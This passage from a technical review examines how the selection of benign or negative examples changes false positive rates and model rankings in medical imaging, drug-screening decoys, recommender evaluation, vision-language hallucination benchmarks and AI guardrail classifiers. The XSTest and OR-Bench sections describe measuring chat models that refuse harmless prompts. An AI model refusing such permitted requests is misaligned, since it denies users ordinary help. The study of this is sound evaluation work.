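| Scans without cancer | 216 of 300 (72%) | 56 of 158 (35%) |
| Share of false positives from those scans | 70.5% | 34.0% |
| False positives per scan without cancer | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| False positives per scan with cancer | 10.0 | 8.8 |

The last two rows give Shu and colleagues' counts per scan, averaged over five training runs. Within each collection, scans with and without cancer produced nearly the same number of false positives per scan, so the share of false positives that came from cancer-free scans roughly matches the share of scans that were cancer-free.

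This difference in origin would affect a classifier's measured FPR only if one group of false positives were harder to classify than the other. The two groups were about equally hard for Shu and colleagues' second-stage program, which removed 28.1% of the false positives from cancer-free PI-CAI scans and about 28.0% of those from scans with a cancer. In Prostate158 the figures were 29.1% and 28.3%. False positives beside a real tumour might be harder for another classifier, for instance if the tumour changes the tissue around it. A team that extracted negatives only from scans with a cancer couldn't compare the two groups, and in PI-CAI it would exclude about 70% of the detector's false positives.

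### Tissue that the extractor leaves out

An automatic step can also remove negatives before they reach the detector. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (Moutselos and Maglogiannis, 2026) studies a program that detects flaws such as folds, blur and pen marks in digitized tissue slides. The program is trained only on clean tissue and flags whatever differs from it, so all its training examples are negatives. A simpler program, the tissue detector, selects these examples by separating tissue from bare glass.

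A common tissue detector, which looks for saturated colour, rejected much of the normal tissue with large clear spaces, such as fat and the air sacs of the lung. As a result, the flaw-finding program never learned that such tissue was normal. Moutselos and Maglogiannis replaced the detector with one based on entropy, a measure of local variation, and removed patches with marker ink. On four clean slides held back from training, the share of tissue wrongly flagged fell from 10.19% to 1.58%.

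They also used each tissue detector to choose which parts of the test slides to score, which separates the detector's effect on training from its effect on testing.

| Tissue detector used for training | Wrongly flagged, scoring tissue found by entropy | Wrongly flagged, scoring tissue found by saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 10.2% | 7.7% |
| Entropy | 1.6% | 1.3% |

Within each column, the scored tissue is the same, and training reduces the error by more than 80% in both cases. The top row shows how the test affects the measured error of a single trained program, which falls by a quarter, from 10.2% to 7.7%, when only the tissue found by saturation is scored. A team that switched to entropy for both training and testing would report a fall in error from 7.7% to 1.6%, which would understate the gain because the new test was harder.

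The training effect depended on which tissue was in the training set. Removing the marker ink alone made no difference, and the improvement remained when the new training set, also without ink, was cut to the size of the old one. But the test had only four clean slides, and much of the gain came from one fatty breast slide, where the share wrongly flagged fell from 47% to 7%. Another kind of flaw detector, which compares each patch with stored examples of normal tissue, improved by only 15%. On 55 clean images from other centres, the original program's error fell by about a fifth, but the confidence interval just included no change.

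The earlier benchmark used saturation both to choose the training tissue and to define the scored region, so it mostly did not test the tissue missing from training. Moutselos and Maglogiannis recommend reporting the two choices separately. Their wider scored region is still incomplete, because the program skips any window of a slide in which the saturation method detects less than 10% tissue.

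## Constructed negatives in drug screening, recommendation and image description

Researchers can also construct negatives by a rule, for example by pairing a photograph with the name of an object that isn't in it. They do this on a large scale to test drug screening, recommendation and image description. In each field, researchers later changed the negatives or checked their labels, and the results changed too.

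### Decoy molecules

Most drugs work by binding to a particular protein, called the target. Virtual screening programs rank molecules by how likely they are to bind to it, so that chemists can test only the most promising ones. The positives used to evaluate these programs are "actives", molecules that bound to the target in the laboratory. Confirmed negatives are harder to get because nobody has tested most molecules against most proteins.

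The negatives in DUD-E, a benchmark from 2012, are decoys, which are molecules that its makers presumed to be inactive. It has 102 targets, 22,886 actives and over a million decoys, or more than 40 per active. Each decoy has to match an active in simple properties such as weight, so that a program can't separate the two by size alone, but it has to have a different structure. For each active, the makers ranked the candidate decoys by structural similarity to it and removed the most similar 75%. They did this to avoid including molecules that actually bind to the target. According to *Decoys Selection in Benchmarking Datasets*, several studies had found such molecules among the decoys of an earlier version.

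Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, trained a neural network for each target on half of its actives and 500 decoys, then tested it on the other half and another 500 decoys. The network's input was a three-dimensional model of the molecule in the protein's binding site, and its average AUC was 0.98. A second network, trained on the same molecules with the protein replaced by a single dummy atom, also had an average AUC of 0.98, and the two networks' scores for the same target differed by only 0.001 on average. The networks did just as well without the protein on a test that was supposed to measure whether they could tell which molecules bind to it.

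A much simpler program, which labels a molecule according to the most similar molecules in its training data, had an AUC above 0.90 on 97 of the 102 targets. DUD-E's selection rule helps explain this, because it removed candidate decoys that closely resembled the actives they were matched to. Actives for the same target often share a basic structure, so a program can do well just by checking whether a molecule resembles a known active. In a real library, this check would also pick out molecules that resemble actives but don't bind. DUD-E's rule removes many of these hard negatives.

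Chen and colleagues replaced the decoys with actives from the other 101 targets to measure how much the decoys had helped. They used a docking program, which estimates how well a molecule fits a protein, to choose up to 50 of the best-rated binders to the new target from each of the others. They didn't retrain the networks, which took only the molecules as input and not the protein.

| Network trained on | AUC with DUD-E decoys | AUC with other targets' actives as decoys |
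|---|---|---|
| The same target | 0.983 | 0.927 |
| A target with a similar function | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| A target with a different function | 0.618 | 0.500 |

The bottom row is the clearest evidence that the decoys had features that revealed their label. A network trained only on molecules for an unrelated protein should do no better than guessing, but it scored 0.618 with DUD-E decoys, apparently because it had learned what they look like in general. The top row is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues attribute the whole fall to the loss of this pattern, but the docking program may also have selected harder negatives. Some of the new decoys might even bind to the target, which would make their labels wrong.

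Testing on new proteins doesn't solve the problem if their decoys are chosen by the same rule. Chen and colleagues trained networks on ten targets and tested them on the other 92. The average AUC was 0.80 whether or not the networks' input included the protein. A team that ran only the version with the protein might have concluded that its network had learned general rules of binding. When actives from other targets were used as decoys, the average fell to about 0.54.

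The leak mainly helps programs that train on decoys made by the same rule. Two networks trained instead on known protein structures with bound molecules averaged only 0.71 and 0.63 on DUD-E, compared with 0.73 for Vina, a conventional docking program.

Property matching also left some simple differences between actives and decoys. *In Need of Bias Control*, by Sieg, Flachsenberg and Rarey, reports many cases in which a single property, such as the number of hydrogen-bond acceptors, separates the two very well. Chen and colleagues cite another finding from that paper, that every DUD-E molecule heavier than 500 daltons is an active. A program that flagged only those molecules as active would therefore produce no false positives on DUD-E.

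Closer matching can fix differences in properties between decoys and actives without making the actives harder to recognise by structure. *Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning* describes DeepCoy, a network that generates decoys whose properties match the actives more closely. The decoys' average structural similarity to the actives stayed about the same as in DUD-E (0.26 against 0.25), so a program could probably still recognise actives by their resemblance to each other. Because the network generates all of the decoys and none of the actives, the decoys might also share a pattern that distinguishes them from the actives.

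Researchers still use similarity limits. DUDE-Z, a successor with 43 targets, also matches electric charge. It accepts only decoys with a similarity of at most 0.35 to any active, on a scale where 1 means identical structural fingerprints, according to *Integrating Machine Learning-Based Pose Sampling with Established Scoring Functions for Virtual Screening*. *Skill-File-Guided Virtual Screening*, a 2026 study of a single target, built 9,829 decoys with a similar limit. It also excluded every molecule with a recorded test against that target, whatever the result. This keeps out known binders but also discards molecules that laboratories had found inactive, which would have been the most trustworthy negatives.

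### Molecules tested in the laboratory

LIT-PCBA, a benchmark from 2020, takes its inactives from laboratory tests, so they don't have to differ in structure from the actives. It covers 15 targets and divides the molecules into training and validation sets with a method meant to reduce misleading similarities between the two. Sieg and colleagues had already found very high scores on DUD-E in cases where the measure behind this method detected no bias, so a good result on that measure doesn't rule out other leaks.

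Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025), in *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, call the benchmark "fundamentally compromised". Ignoring differences in three-dimensional arrangement, they found 2,491 inactives that appear in both the training and validation sets. For one target, they found 323 pairs of very similar actives split between the two sets.

They then tested a program that learns nothing and scores each molecule by its similarity to the nearest active molecule in the training set. They measured the enrichment factor, which is how many times more actives the top 1% of the ranking contains than a random 1% would. The program's median over the 15 targets was 4.15, the same as for two published neural networks that compare molecules in three dimensions. Its mean was 4.35, lower than the networks' means of 4.66 and 5.21.

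This evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The simple program could use all the training actives, whereas the networks apparently compared molecules only with those in published structures of the protein. When the simple program used only these reference molecules, its median enrichment factor fell to 1.30 and its mean to 2.34, well below those of both networks. The enrichment factors are also very noisy, because five of the targets have fewer than ten actives in validation. OPRK1 has six, so finding one of them in the top 1% raises its enrichment factor from 0 to 16.7.

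The repeated inactives can't explain the simple program's score, since it never uses inactives. The repeated inactives are also only about 0.4% of the 656,000 validation inactives. The more serious problem is the similarity between training and validation actives, caused by how the makers split the data. LIT-PCBA's laboratory-tested inactives may therefore be better negatives than DUD-E's decoys, even if a program can still score well by memorizing known actives.

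### Random samples from a catalogue

A recommender ranks a catalogue of films or products for each user. To test it, researchers withhold an item the user chose and see where the recommender ranks it, with the rest of the catalogue as negatives. Catalogues often contain tens of thousands to millions of items, according to Communications of the ACM, so many researchers save time by ranking the withheld item against only a small random sample of the other items.

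Rendle (2019), in *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling*, showed that this shortcut can change which system scores highest. A random sample has, on average, the same mix of negatives as the catalogue, so the expected AUC stays the same. But measures that give most of the weight to the top positions do change, and researchers often use them because users look mainly at the top of a list.

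Suppose the withheld item ranks 100th out of 10,000. Of the other 9,999 items, 99 rank above it, so a randomly sampled item has a 0.99% chance of ranking above it. With 99 sampled items, an average of 99 × 0.0099 = 0.98 will rank above it, giving an expected rank of 1.98. In general, if r is the rank in the full catalogue, n the number of items in it and m the sample size, then

expected rank in the sample = 1 + m × (r − 1) / (n − 1)

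The item ranks first in about 37% of samples and almost always in the top ten. But a user who looks at only the first ten recommendations from the full catalogue would never see it.

Krichene and Rendle's *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation* gives an example with three systems and five withheld items. The metric is average precision, which here is the average of 1/rank over the five items.

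| System | Ranks among 10,000 items | Average precision, full catalogue | Average precision, 99 sampled items | AUC, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 | 0.990 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0.010 | 0.336 | 0.555 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.101 | 0.325 | 0.843 |

C is the best system on the full catalogue because it ranks one item second, which scores 0.5, while each of A's items scores 0.01. In the sample, that item almost always comes first and scores about 1, but A's five items now average 0.63 each, so A wins easily and C drops to last place. The order also depends on the sample size. With about 200 sampled items, the order is still A, B, C, but with about 500, C is ahead of both.

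Krichene and Rendle found the same problem with real recommenders and film ratings. With sampled negatives, the worst recommender scored best on the measures that emphasise the top of the list. Repeating the sampling would not have corrected this, because the scores varied little from one sample to the next.

Their simplest correction converts the sampled rank back into an estimate of the full rank before calculating the measure:

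estimated rank = 1 + (n − 1) × (sampled rank − 1) / m

With 10,000 items and a sample of 99, the estimated rank can only be 1, 102, 203 and so on, in steps of 101. It equals the true rank on average, but the average precision calculated from it can be far off. An item that really ranks 100th has an estimated rank of 1 in 37% of samples, where it scores 1. In the other samples it scores less than 0.01. Its expected score is therefore 0.38, which is lower than the uncorrected 0.63 but still far above the true 0.01.

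The same calculation gives 0.27 for B and 0.22 for C, so the corrected order is still wrong in this example. A sample of 99 is too small to show whether an item ranks 2nd or 40th. With 1,000 sampled items, the steps would shrink to about 10 ranks.

The correction also makes the result vary more between samples. Across repeated samples, A's uncorrected average precision had a standard deviation of 0.13, and the correction would raise it to about 0.21. Krichene and Rendle's second method allows some bias to reduce the variance. It assigns a value to each possible sampled rank to minimise the squared bias plus a constant times the variance, and researchers have to choose the constant carefully.

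In the experiment with real recommenders, both corrections identified the true order more often than the uncorrected measures did, and the second method did better. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024), a dissertation on the same problem, describes the second method as the only competitive one of Krichene and Rendle's corrections. They recommend ranking the full catalogue whenever possible.

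### Objects that are not in the picture

Models that describe images sometimes mention objects that aren't there. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a benchmark made up of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" It uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which people labelled 80 kinds of object. Each photograph comes with three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent.

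Li and colleagues chose the absent objects in three ways. The random version draws them from all the objects not labelled in that photograph. The popular version uses the absent objects that are most common in the collection. The adversarial version uses those that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph, such as a keyboard when there is a laptop. They added the last two versions because four earlier models had tended to mention absent objects that were common or that often appeared with the objects in the photograph.

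InstructBLIP, the best of the five models they tested in 2023, had these results:

| Absent objects | Accuracy | F1 | Sensitivity | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.7% | 89.3% | 93.9% | 16.5% |
| Popular | 81.4% | 83.5% | 93.9% | 31.2% |
| Adversarial | 74.4% | 78.5% | 93.3% | 44.6% |

F1, POPE's main measure, is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. The FPR can be calculated from the accuracy and sensitivity because half of the questions are about absent objects. The questions about present objects are the same in all three versions, so InstructBLIP's sensitivity hardly changes, but its FPR nearly triples. InstructBLIP was not one of the four models that inspired the popular and adversarial rules, yet the objects these rules select are hard for it too. MultiModal-GPT answered yes to almost every question, whichever absent objects were chosen, so it had an accuracy of 50%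 and an F1 of 66.7% in every version.

For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people re-examined all 500 photographs in POPE and agreed on whether each object was present, absent or ambiguous. Of the objects that POPE labels as present, 9.3% were absent and 13.8% were ambiguous. In one photograph, the original annotators had mistaken a scooter for a motorcycle, and in another, parsley for broccoli. The labels for absent objects were more accurate, but their accuracy depended on the rule used to choose the objects. Neuhaus and Hein confirmed 98.4% of the random labels, 93.0% of the popular ones and 90.5% of the adversarial ones. Objects that usually appear alongside those in the photograph are more likely to be there too, perhaps behind glass or in the background.

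They then corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models on both versions. The table gives F1 and rank for three of the models.

| Model | POPE, random | POPE, adversarial | RePOPE, random | RePOPE, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 94.7% (1st) | 85.9% (9th) | 95.0% (4th) | 87.7% (13th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 90.4% (12th) | 87.2% (3rd) | 95.5% (3rd) | 93.1% (1st) |
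| Ovis2-4B | 91.8% (8th) | 88.0% (2nd) | 95.9% (1st) | 92.5% (2nd) |

Even with the original labels, changing the absent objects moved InternVL2.5-26B from first to ninth and InternVL2.5-78B from twelfth to third. Correcting the labels also changed the ranking by average across the three versions, with InternVL2.5-26B falling from first to tenth, InternVL2.5-78B rising from twelfth to second and Ovis2-4B rising from third to first.

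Most of this second change came from the positives. InternVL2.5-78B answered "yes" less often than InternVL2.5-26B, and POPE had counted many of its correct or debatable "no" answers as misses. The correction reduced its misses from 254 to 78. InternVL2.5-26B started with fewer misses, so it gained less. Its misses fell from 98 to 12, and it still had about 215 false alarms per version.

The correction also gave the random version some hard negatives. It changed the labels of about 140 objects from present to absent, and in many of these cases people had already mistaken something else for the object. InternVL2.5-26B's false alarms on the random version rose from 60 to 111, so it must have answered yes for at least 51 of these 140 objects, or 36%, compared with an FPR of 4% on the original random negatives.

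In the adversarial version, the same model's false alarms fell from 361 to 317, because some of them had been correct answers or ambiguous cases. The difference in its FPR between the random and adversarial versions shrank from 20 percentage points to 14. Adversarial objects are still harder for this model, but by less than the original labels indicated.

Label errors matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single look at the image. On POPE, 234 of these answers were wrong according to the original labels. After the labels were corrected, 137 of them counted as right, 41 were excluded as ambiguous, and 56 were real mistakes.

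### Difficulty, label leakage and label error

A change of negatives can affect a score in three ways that call for different responses. The negatives may be more or less difficult, meaning that they are correctly labelled but resemble the positives to a greater or lesser degree. The way they were made may leak the label, so that a classifier can recognise them without doing the intended task. Or some of them may have the wrong label and really be positives. (The reversal in the recommendation example needs none of these. It comes from the number of negatives and a measure that depends on rank, although some "irrelevant" items may also be ones the user would have liked.)

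A classifier that scores low on difficult negatives has a real weakness, but how much it matters depends on how common such negatives are in practice.

Leakage usually raises the score of a classifier trained on negatives made in the same way as the test negatives. Testers can check for it by hiding the information the task requires, as Chen and colleagues did with the protein. If the score barely changes, the classifier isn't using that information. They can also test the same classifier on negatives made by a different rule, but the score may fall simply because the new negatives are harder.

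Label error tends to lower a good classifier's score, because the classifier correctly flags positives mislabelled as negatives and the test counts them as false positives. A tester who sees the false positive rate rise after changing the negatives might therefore wrongly conclude that the new ones are harder.

Reducing one of these problems can make another worse. To avoid label errors, DUD-E removed candidates that resembled actives, but this made the remaining decoys easier to tell from actives and leaked the label. POPE's adversarial rule made the questions harder but also produced more wrong and ambiguous labels. Leakage can also raise a score by as much as label errors lower it, so a plausible score doesn't show that the negatives are sound.

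Checking labels is the most direct way to separate label error from difficulty. If testers recheck only the negatives that a classifier flagged, however, the number of false alarms can fall but never rise. Neuhaus and Hein checked every question, and their corrections nearly doubled the false alarms of most models on the random version.

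## Benign prompts in benchmarks for guardrail classifiers

Guardrail classifiers can screen both the prompts that people send to an AI system and the system's responses. Their positives are harmful texts, and their negatives are harmless ones, which correspond to normal tissue in the mammography studies. Testers can write harmless prompts by hand, have language models generate and filter them, or take them from the logs of a real service.

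The arithmetic of the negative mix carries over unchanged, and the result still depends on who or what selected the negatives.

Biopsies had confirmed every mass in the Michigan studies, but no laboratory test can show that a prompt is harmful, because that depends on a policy. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that deletes emails without permission, which breaks the rules for agents but may not fit the usual definitions of harmful content. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a guardrail for Russian and English whose policy treats obscene language as unsafe, and it calls such choices product decisions. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that lets each operator choose which groups of risks to check and set a separate threshold for each category. The same flagged prompt can therefore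 be a false positive for one operator and a correct flag for another.

People also disagree when they apply the same policy. Oblakov and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.55 to 0.72 among the annotators of WildGuardMix, a large collection described below.

Users adapt to a guardrail. People who want a harmful answer reword their request until it gets through, and people with a harmless request may reword it after a refusal or give up. Logs from a service therefore partly reflect the guardrail that was running at the time.

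### Hand-written prompts: XSTest

XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The safe prompts use alarming words harmlessly. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of "killing" a computer process, and another safe prompt asks how not to "bomb" a test at school. The unsafe prompts are contrasts that use similar words to ask for something harmful. A classifier that relies on the words alone will make many errors on one group or the other.

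In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) gradually revealed an XSTest prompt about a fictional character's credit card details to four guardrails and recorded the probability each one assigned to the prompt being unsafe. The phrase "credit card details" influenced the verdict most, and moving it to another part of the prompt could reverse the decision.

Röttger and colleagues designed XSTest to find chat models that refuse too much, so many studies use it to measure refusals instead of a classifier's flags. These studies need a second program to decide whether each reply is a refusal. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses the WildGuard classifier for this and counts any unreadable WildGuard verdict as a non-refusal, which can understate the refusal rate. A guardrail gives its own verdict, so it doesn't need a second program, but its FPR isn't directly comparable with a chat model's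 refusal rate.

XSTest is also small, with only 250 safe prompts. Arbiter, the guardrail in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, wrongly flagged 12 of them, an FPR of 4.8% with a margin of error of about ±2.6 percentage points. The safe prompts come in ten types with 25 of each, so if a guardrail flags none of the prompts of one type, its FPR for that type could still be as high as about 12% by the rule of three.

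XSTest can show whether a guardrail mistakes alarming words for harmful intent. Because its prompts were chosen to provoke this mistake, the error rate on them doesn't show how often it happens in use.

### Generated prompts: OR-Bench

OR-Bench used one language model to rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still sounded harmful, and other models to filter out any they classified as harmful. Its hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that several large chat models refused.

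The hard subset resembles a set of extracted false positives because it consists of prompts that particular models misclassified. A high FPR on it therefore shows that a guardrail makes the same mistakes as those models. As with the lung nodules, some of these apparent mistakes may be label errors.

Results also depend heavily on which part of OR-Bench testers use. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard flagged 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts (2.2%) and 11 of 805 general instructions from AlpacaEval (1.4%), a difference that could be due to chance. Oblakov and colleagues tested 35 guardrails on the hard subset and found a median FPR of 58.3%. Llama Guard may be more permissive than most guardrails, but the gap is so large that the 1,000 OR-Bench prompts probably didn't come from the hard subset.

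### Prompts from users and mixed sources: ToxicChat and WildGuardMix

ToxicChat, which Lin and colleagues published in 2023, contains prompts that real people typed into an online demonstration of an open-source chatbot. They include typing errors, fragments and odd requests that someone writing test prompts would be unlikely to invent. ToxicChat probably has the most realistic mix of negatives of the four collections, but that mix represents only people who were trying out one chatbot in 2023.

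WildGuardMix (Han and colleagues, 2024) combines generated prompts, prompts from real users and prompts written by annotators. Its coverage is wide, with both plain requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised to get past a model's safety rules. But a classifier's overall score on it depends on how many of the prompts came from each source.

In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained three versions of one guardrail, each on a different collection. One of the collections was Aegis 2.0, another set of labelled prompts. They tested each version on all three collections. The table gives F1 for the harmful class.

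| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0% | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| ToxicChat | 79.4% | 73.8% | 83.7% |

Each version scored highest on the collection it was trained on. A collection's training and test portions share a labelling policy and a style of prompt, and either could explain the result. F1 also depends on the harmful prompts, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the negatives.

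Islam and colleagues also list older scores, which are only slightly below the best newer ones. WildGuard, the guardrail released with WildGuardMix, had an F1 of 88.9% on the WildGuardMix test set, where the best newer result is 89.4%. ToxicChat-T5-Large, an early classifier trained on ToxicChat, had 82.2% on ToxicChat, where the best newer result is 83.7%. Progress may have been this slow partly because many of the remaining errors are disputed labels.

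### One guardrail on several benign sets

Oblakov and colleagues tested all 35 guardrails with the same program, so one guardrail's FPR can be compared across sets. The table shows the FPR of their own model, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, and the median for all 35 where they report it.

| Harmless texts | FPR of HiveTraceGuard-Pro | Median FPR of 35 guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Russian requests | 1.6% | – |
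| Disguised Russian requests | 13.2% | – |
| Aegis 2.0, English requests | 15.2% | – |
| XSTest | 35.6% | 10.0% |
| PolyGuard, English requests | 36.7% | 8.9% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 60.7% | 58.3% |
| RTP-LX, Russian responses | 92.1% | 90.5% |

Every row uses the same model and threshold, so the false positive rate varies from 1.6% to 92.1% only because the harmless texts differ. If 98% of a service's harmless traffic resembled the unmodified Russian requests and 2% resembled XSTest, the rate would be 2.3%.

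The medians help to separate a difficult set from a weakness of this model. HiveTraceGuard-Pro does much worse than the median on XSTest and PolyGuard, but about as badly as the others on OR-Bench's hard subset. On the RTP-LX responses, at least half of the guardrails flag more than 90% of the texts labelled harmless. The benchmark and the guardrails probably define harm differently there, although a small sample could also play a part. (The English version has only 26 harmless responses.)

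Disguising requests also raised the FPR less than the table suggests. The disguised requests are all versions of 450 harmless requests written as counterparts to harmful ones, with changes such as random capitals or the wrong keyboard layout. The original 450 were already harder than average to classify correctly. In a second test program, the model flagged 5.3% of them before the changes and 13.9% afterwards. Disguise therefore raised the FPR to about 2.6 times its earlier value, whereas the first two rows suggest eight times.

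### Changes in rank between benign sets

Some guardrails almost certainly swap places between XSTest and OR-Bench. Oblakov and colleagues publish a score for each benchmark that is the harmonic mean of specificity (1 − FPR) and sensitivity. Sensitivity can't exceed 1, so a score of h means that

specificity ≥ h / (2 − h)

Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B scored 0.916 on XSTest, so its false positive rate (FPR) was at most 15.5%. The same calculation gives upper limits of 14.5% for Shieldstral-1.0-3B and 11.3% for SingGuard-2B. All three had a much lower FPR on XSTest than HiveTraceGuard-Pro, whose FPR was 35.6%.

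On OR-Bench, the three classifiers scored only 0.341, 0.377 and 0.394, while HiveTraceGuard-Pro scored 0.549. These scores appear to combine results on the hard harmless prompts with results on a set of harmful ones. With scores this low, any of the three would have to miss about 60% or more of OR-Bench's harmful prompts to match HiveTraceGuard-Pro's false positive rate (FPR) of 60.7%. That is unlikely, since each caught at least 99% of the harmful prompts in SimpleSafetyTests. If they caught 95% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts, their FPRs on the hard harmless prompts would be between 75% and 79%. A team that wanted few false alarms would therefore prefer any of the three to HiveTraceGuard-Pro after testing on XSTest, but would prefer HiveTraceGuard-Pro after testing on OR-Bench.

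*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found another reversal when it measured how much more often guardrails block harmful prompts than harmless ones. With ordinary harmless prompts, the difference was 87 percentage points for one text guardrail and 80 for a second. With deliberately difficult harmless prompts, it fell to 22 for the first and 71 for the second. If the harmful prompts were the same in both comparisons, the first guardrail's block rate was 65 points higher on difficult harmless prompts than on ordinary ones, while the second's was only 9 points higher. There were 100 prompts of each kind, so the first guardrail's 7-point lead with ordinary prompts could be due to chance, but its 49-point deficit with difficult ones could not.

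Tests of prompt-injection detectors also suggest that a ranking is more likely to hold across benchmarks when their harmless text is similar. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested a range of detectors on harmless text, including the outputs of tools used by AI agents. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the tool outputs in one agent benchmark and 66.9% in another. Ranking the detectors by false positive rate gave a similar order on the two agent benchmarks (a Kendall correlation of 0.67, meaning about five pairs in six were in the same order), but false positive rates on ordinary text did not predict this ranking.

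*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that a test with hard negatives tended to favour the simplest word-based detector, while a larger standard benchmark did not. Detector rankings seem to carry over between test sets of similar material, but not from easy text to hard text.

### Harmless counterparts of harmful prompts

One way to prevent a classifier from relying on vocabulary is to pair every harmful prompt with a similarly worded harmless one. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guardrail trained on such pairs. The paper defines 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories and uses language models to generate examples. Each harmful subcategory has harmless counterparts that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the intent or framing. For instance, a request for help writing a phishing email might become a request for help recognising one. The training data also includes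 general harmless prompts to reduce false alarms on ordinary requests.

The pairs remove topic as a clue to the label, much as taking masses and normal tissue from the same film removed differences between scanners. But they may introduce a new clue, because *HaloGuard 1.0* frames its harmless prompts as educational, journalistic, defensive or clinical. If harmful examples rarely have these framings, a classifier could learn to label a prompt harmless whenever the writer claims to be a journalist, and attackers would soon make that claim. Oblakov and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in their role-play prompts by using 78 of their 84 opening templates with both harmful and harmless content.

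The smaller HaloGuard model had an average false positive rate of 4.3% on seven public benchmarks, and the larger one had 3.5%. The benchmarks left out XSTest and OR-Bench but included SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only harmful prompts and so can't produce a false positive. If SimpleSafetyTests was counted as zero in the 4.3%, the average over the other six is 5.0%. These averages are weak evidence of how well the models handle difficult benign counterparts to harmful prompts, like those they trained on.

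A test can miss false positives if its benign prompts come from the same generator as the training data. *PIDS-Bench* added hard negatives to the training data of two prompt-injection detectors. This removed false positives on curated, template-like prompts but not on 872 harmless prompts from outside sources. No version achieved both an FPR of 10% or less on the outside prompts and an F1 of at least 95% on the main test, even when the number of added examples increased from 100 to 419. Testers should therefore use difficult prompts that the guardrail's developers didn't write or generate.

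### Labels decided by vote

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) also uses harmless twins, this time for attacks on AI agents. Language models wrote the prompts, and seven models then labeled each one. A prompt counts as risky or harmless if at least four models give it that label. The benchmark discards the rest as ambiguous.

With seven yes-or-no votes, one side always has at least four. This rule can therefore discard a prompt only if some models give no usable answer, or if the count treats different kinds of risk separately (for example, three votes for harmless, two for prompt injection and two for malicious code). It may discard very few of the hardest negatives.

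Worse, the vote can turn a hard negative into a positive. If four models wrongly call a harmless prompt risky, the test labels it risky, and a guardrail that correctly lets it through is scored as missing a risky prompt. If the models err independently and each has a 10% chance of misjudging a certain harmless prompt, at least four will do so about 0.3% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, this rises to 50%. The vote is therefore reliable for easy prompts but not for the hardest ones, and errors that the models share would make it less reliable still.

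Two of the seven voters belong to the Qwen3.5 family, which also supplied the base models for SingGuard-NSFA's guardrails. The training data went through a similar filter, which dropped any harmless twin that a Qwen3.5 model classified as risky. The guardrails may therefore classify some prompts the same way the voters do, which would give them an advantage on this test. *SingGuard-NSFA* reports F1 scores of at least 94% on the test, 6 to 12 points above the strongest competitor. Human labels for a random sample of the prompts, including the twins that the filters rejected, would show how much of that lead depends on the voters.

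Mo and colleagues relabelled samples from nine existing collections under one policy, accepting a label only if three models from different companies agreed on both the safety verdict and the type of harm. They sent the other 12,327 of the 32,460 samples (38%) to human judges. Discarding these samples would have taken less work, but would probably have removed many of the hardest harmless examples. Human review keeps those examples in the test, although people can mislabel them too.

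*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that most of its model's apparent misses were errors in the benchmarks' labels, which is plausible given how often annotators disagree. But the review covered only the model's failures, so correcting those labels could only raise its score.

### Benchmarks with few or no harmless examples

Seven of the 19 benchmark groups in Oblakov and colleagues' comparison contain no harmless examples. The score for these groups is sensitivity alone, and a program that flagged everything would get 100%. That program would still get zero overall, because it would get zero on the other twelve groups and the overall score is the geometric mean of all 19.

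One of their own test sets contains 156 requests, all of them attacks, and HiveTraceGuard-Pro caught 91%. Its precision on these requests was necessarily 100%, because there were no harmless requests to flag. The set also has 71 harmless responses, most of which stay in character after an attempted jailbreak. The model flagged 40 of these, a false positive rate (FPR) of 56.3%. It even flagged 22 of the 40 replies in which an assistant safely refused the request. On another set of responses, its FPR was 4.3%.

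Even when a benchmark includes some harmless examples, a guardrail can get a high F1 score by flagging too much. On the English part of XSafety, two guardrails flagged every harmless item and still had F1 scores of 96.0% and 71.7%. The highest F1 score among the 31 guardrails with a false positive rate below 95% was 67.5%.

When harmful items are rare, a few extra false positives cut precision sharply. Oblakov and colleagues ran HiveTraceGuard-Pro on the same 945 responses, of which only 61 (6.5%) were harmful, with two test programs that served the model differently. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

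| | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison program | 51 of 61 | 23 of 884 | 2.6% | 68.9% |
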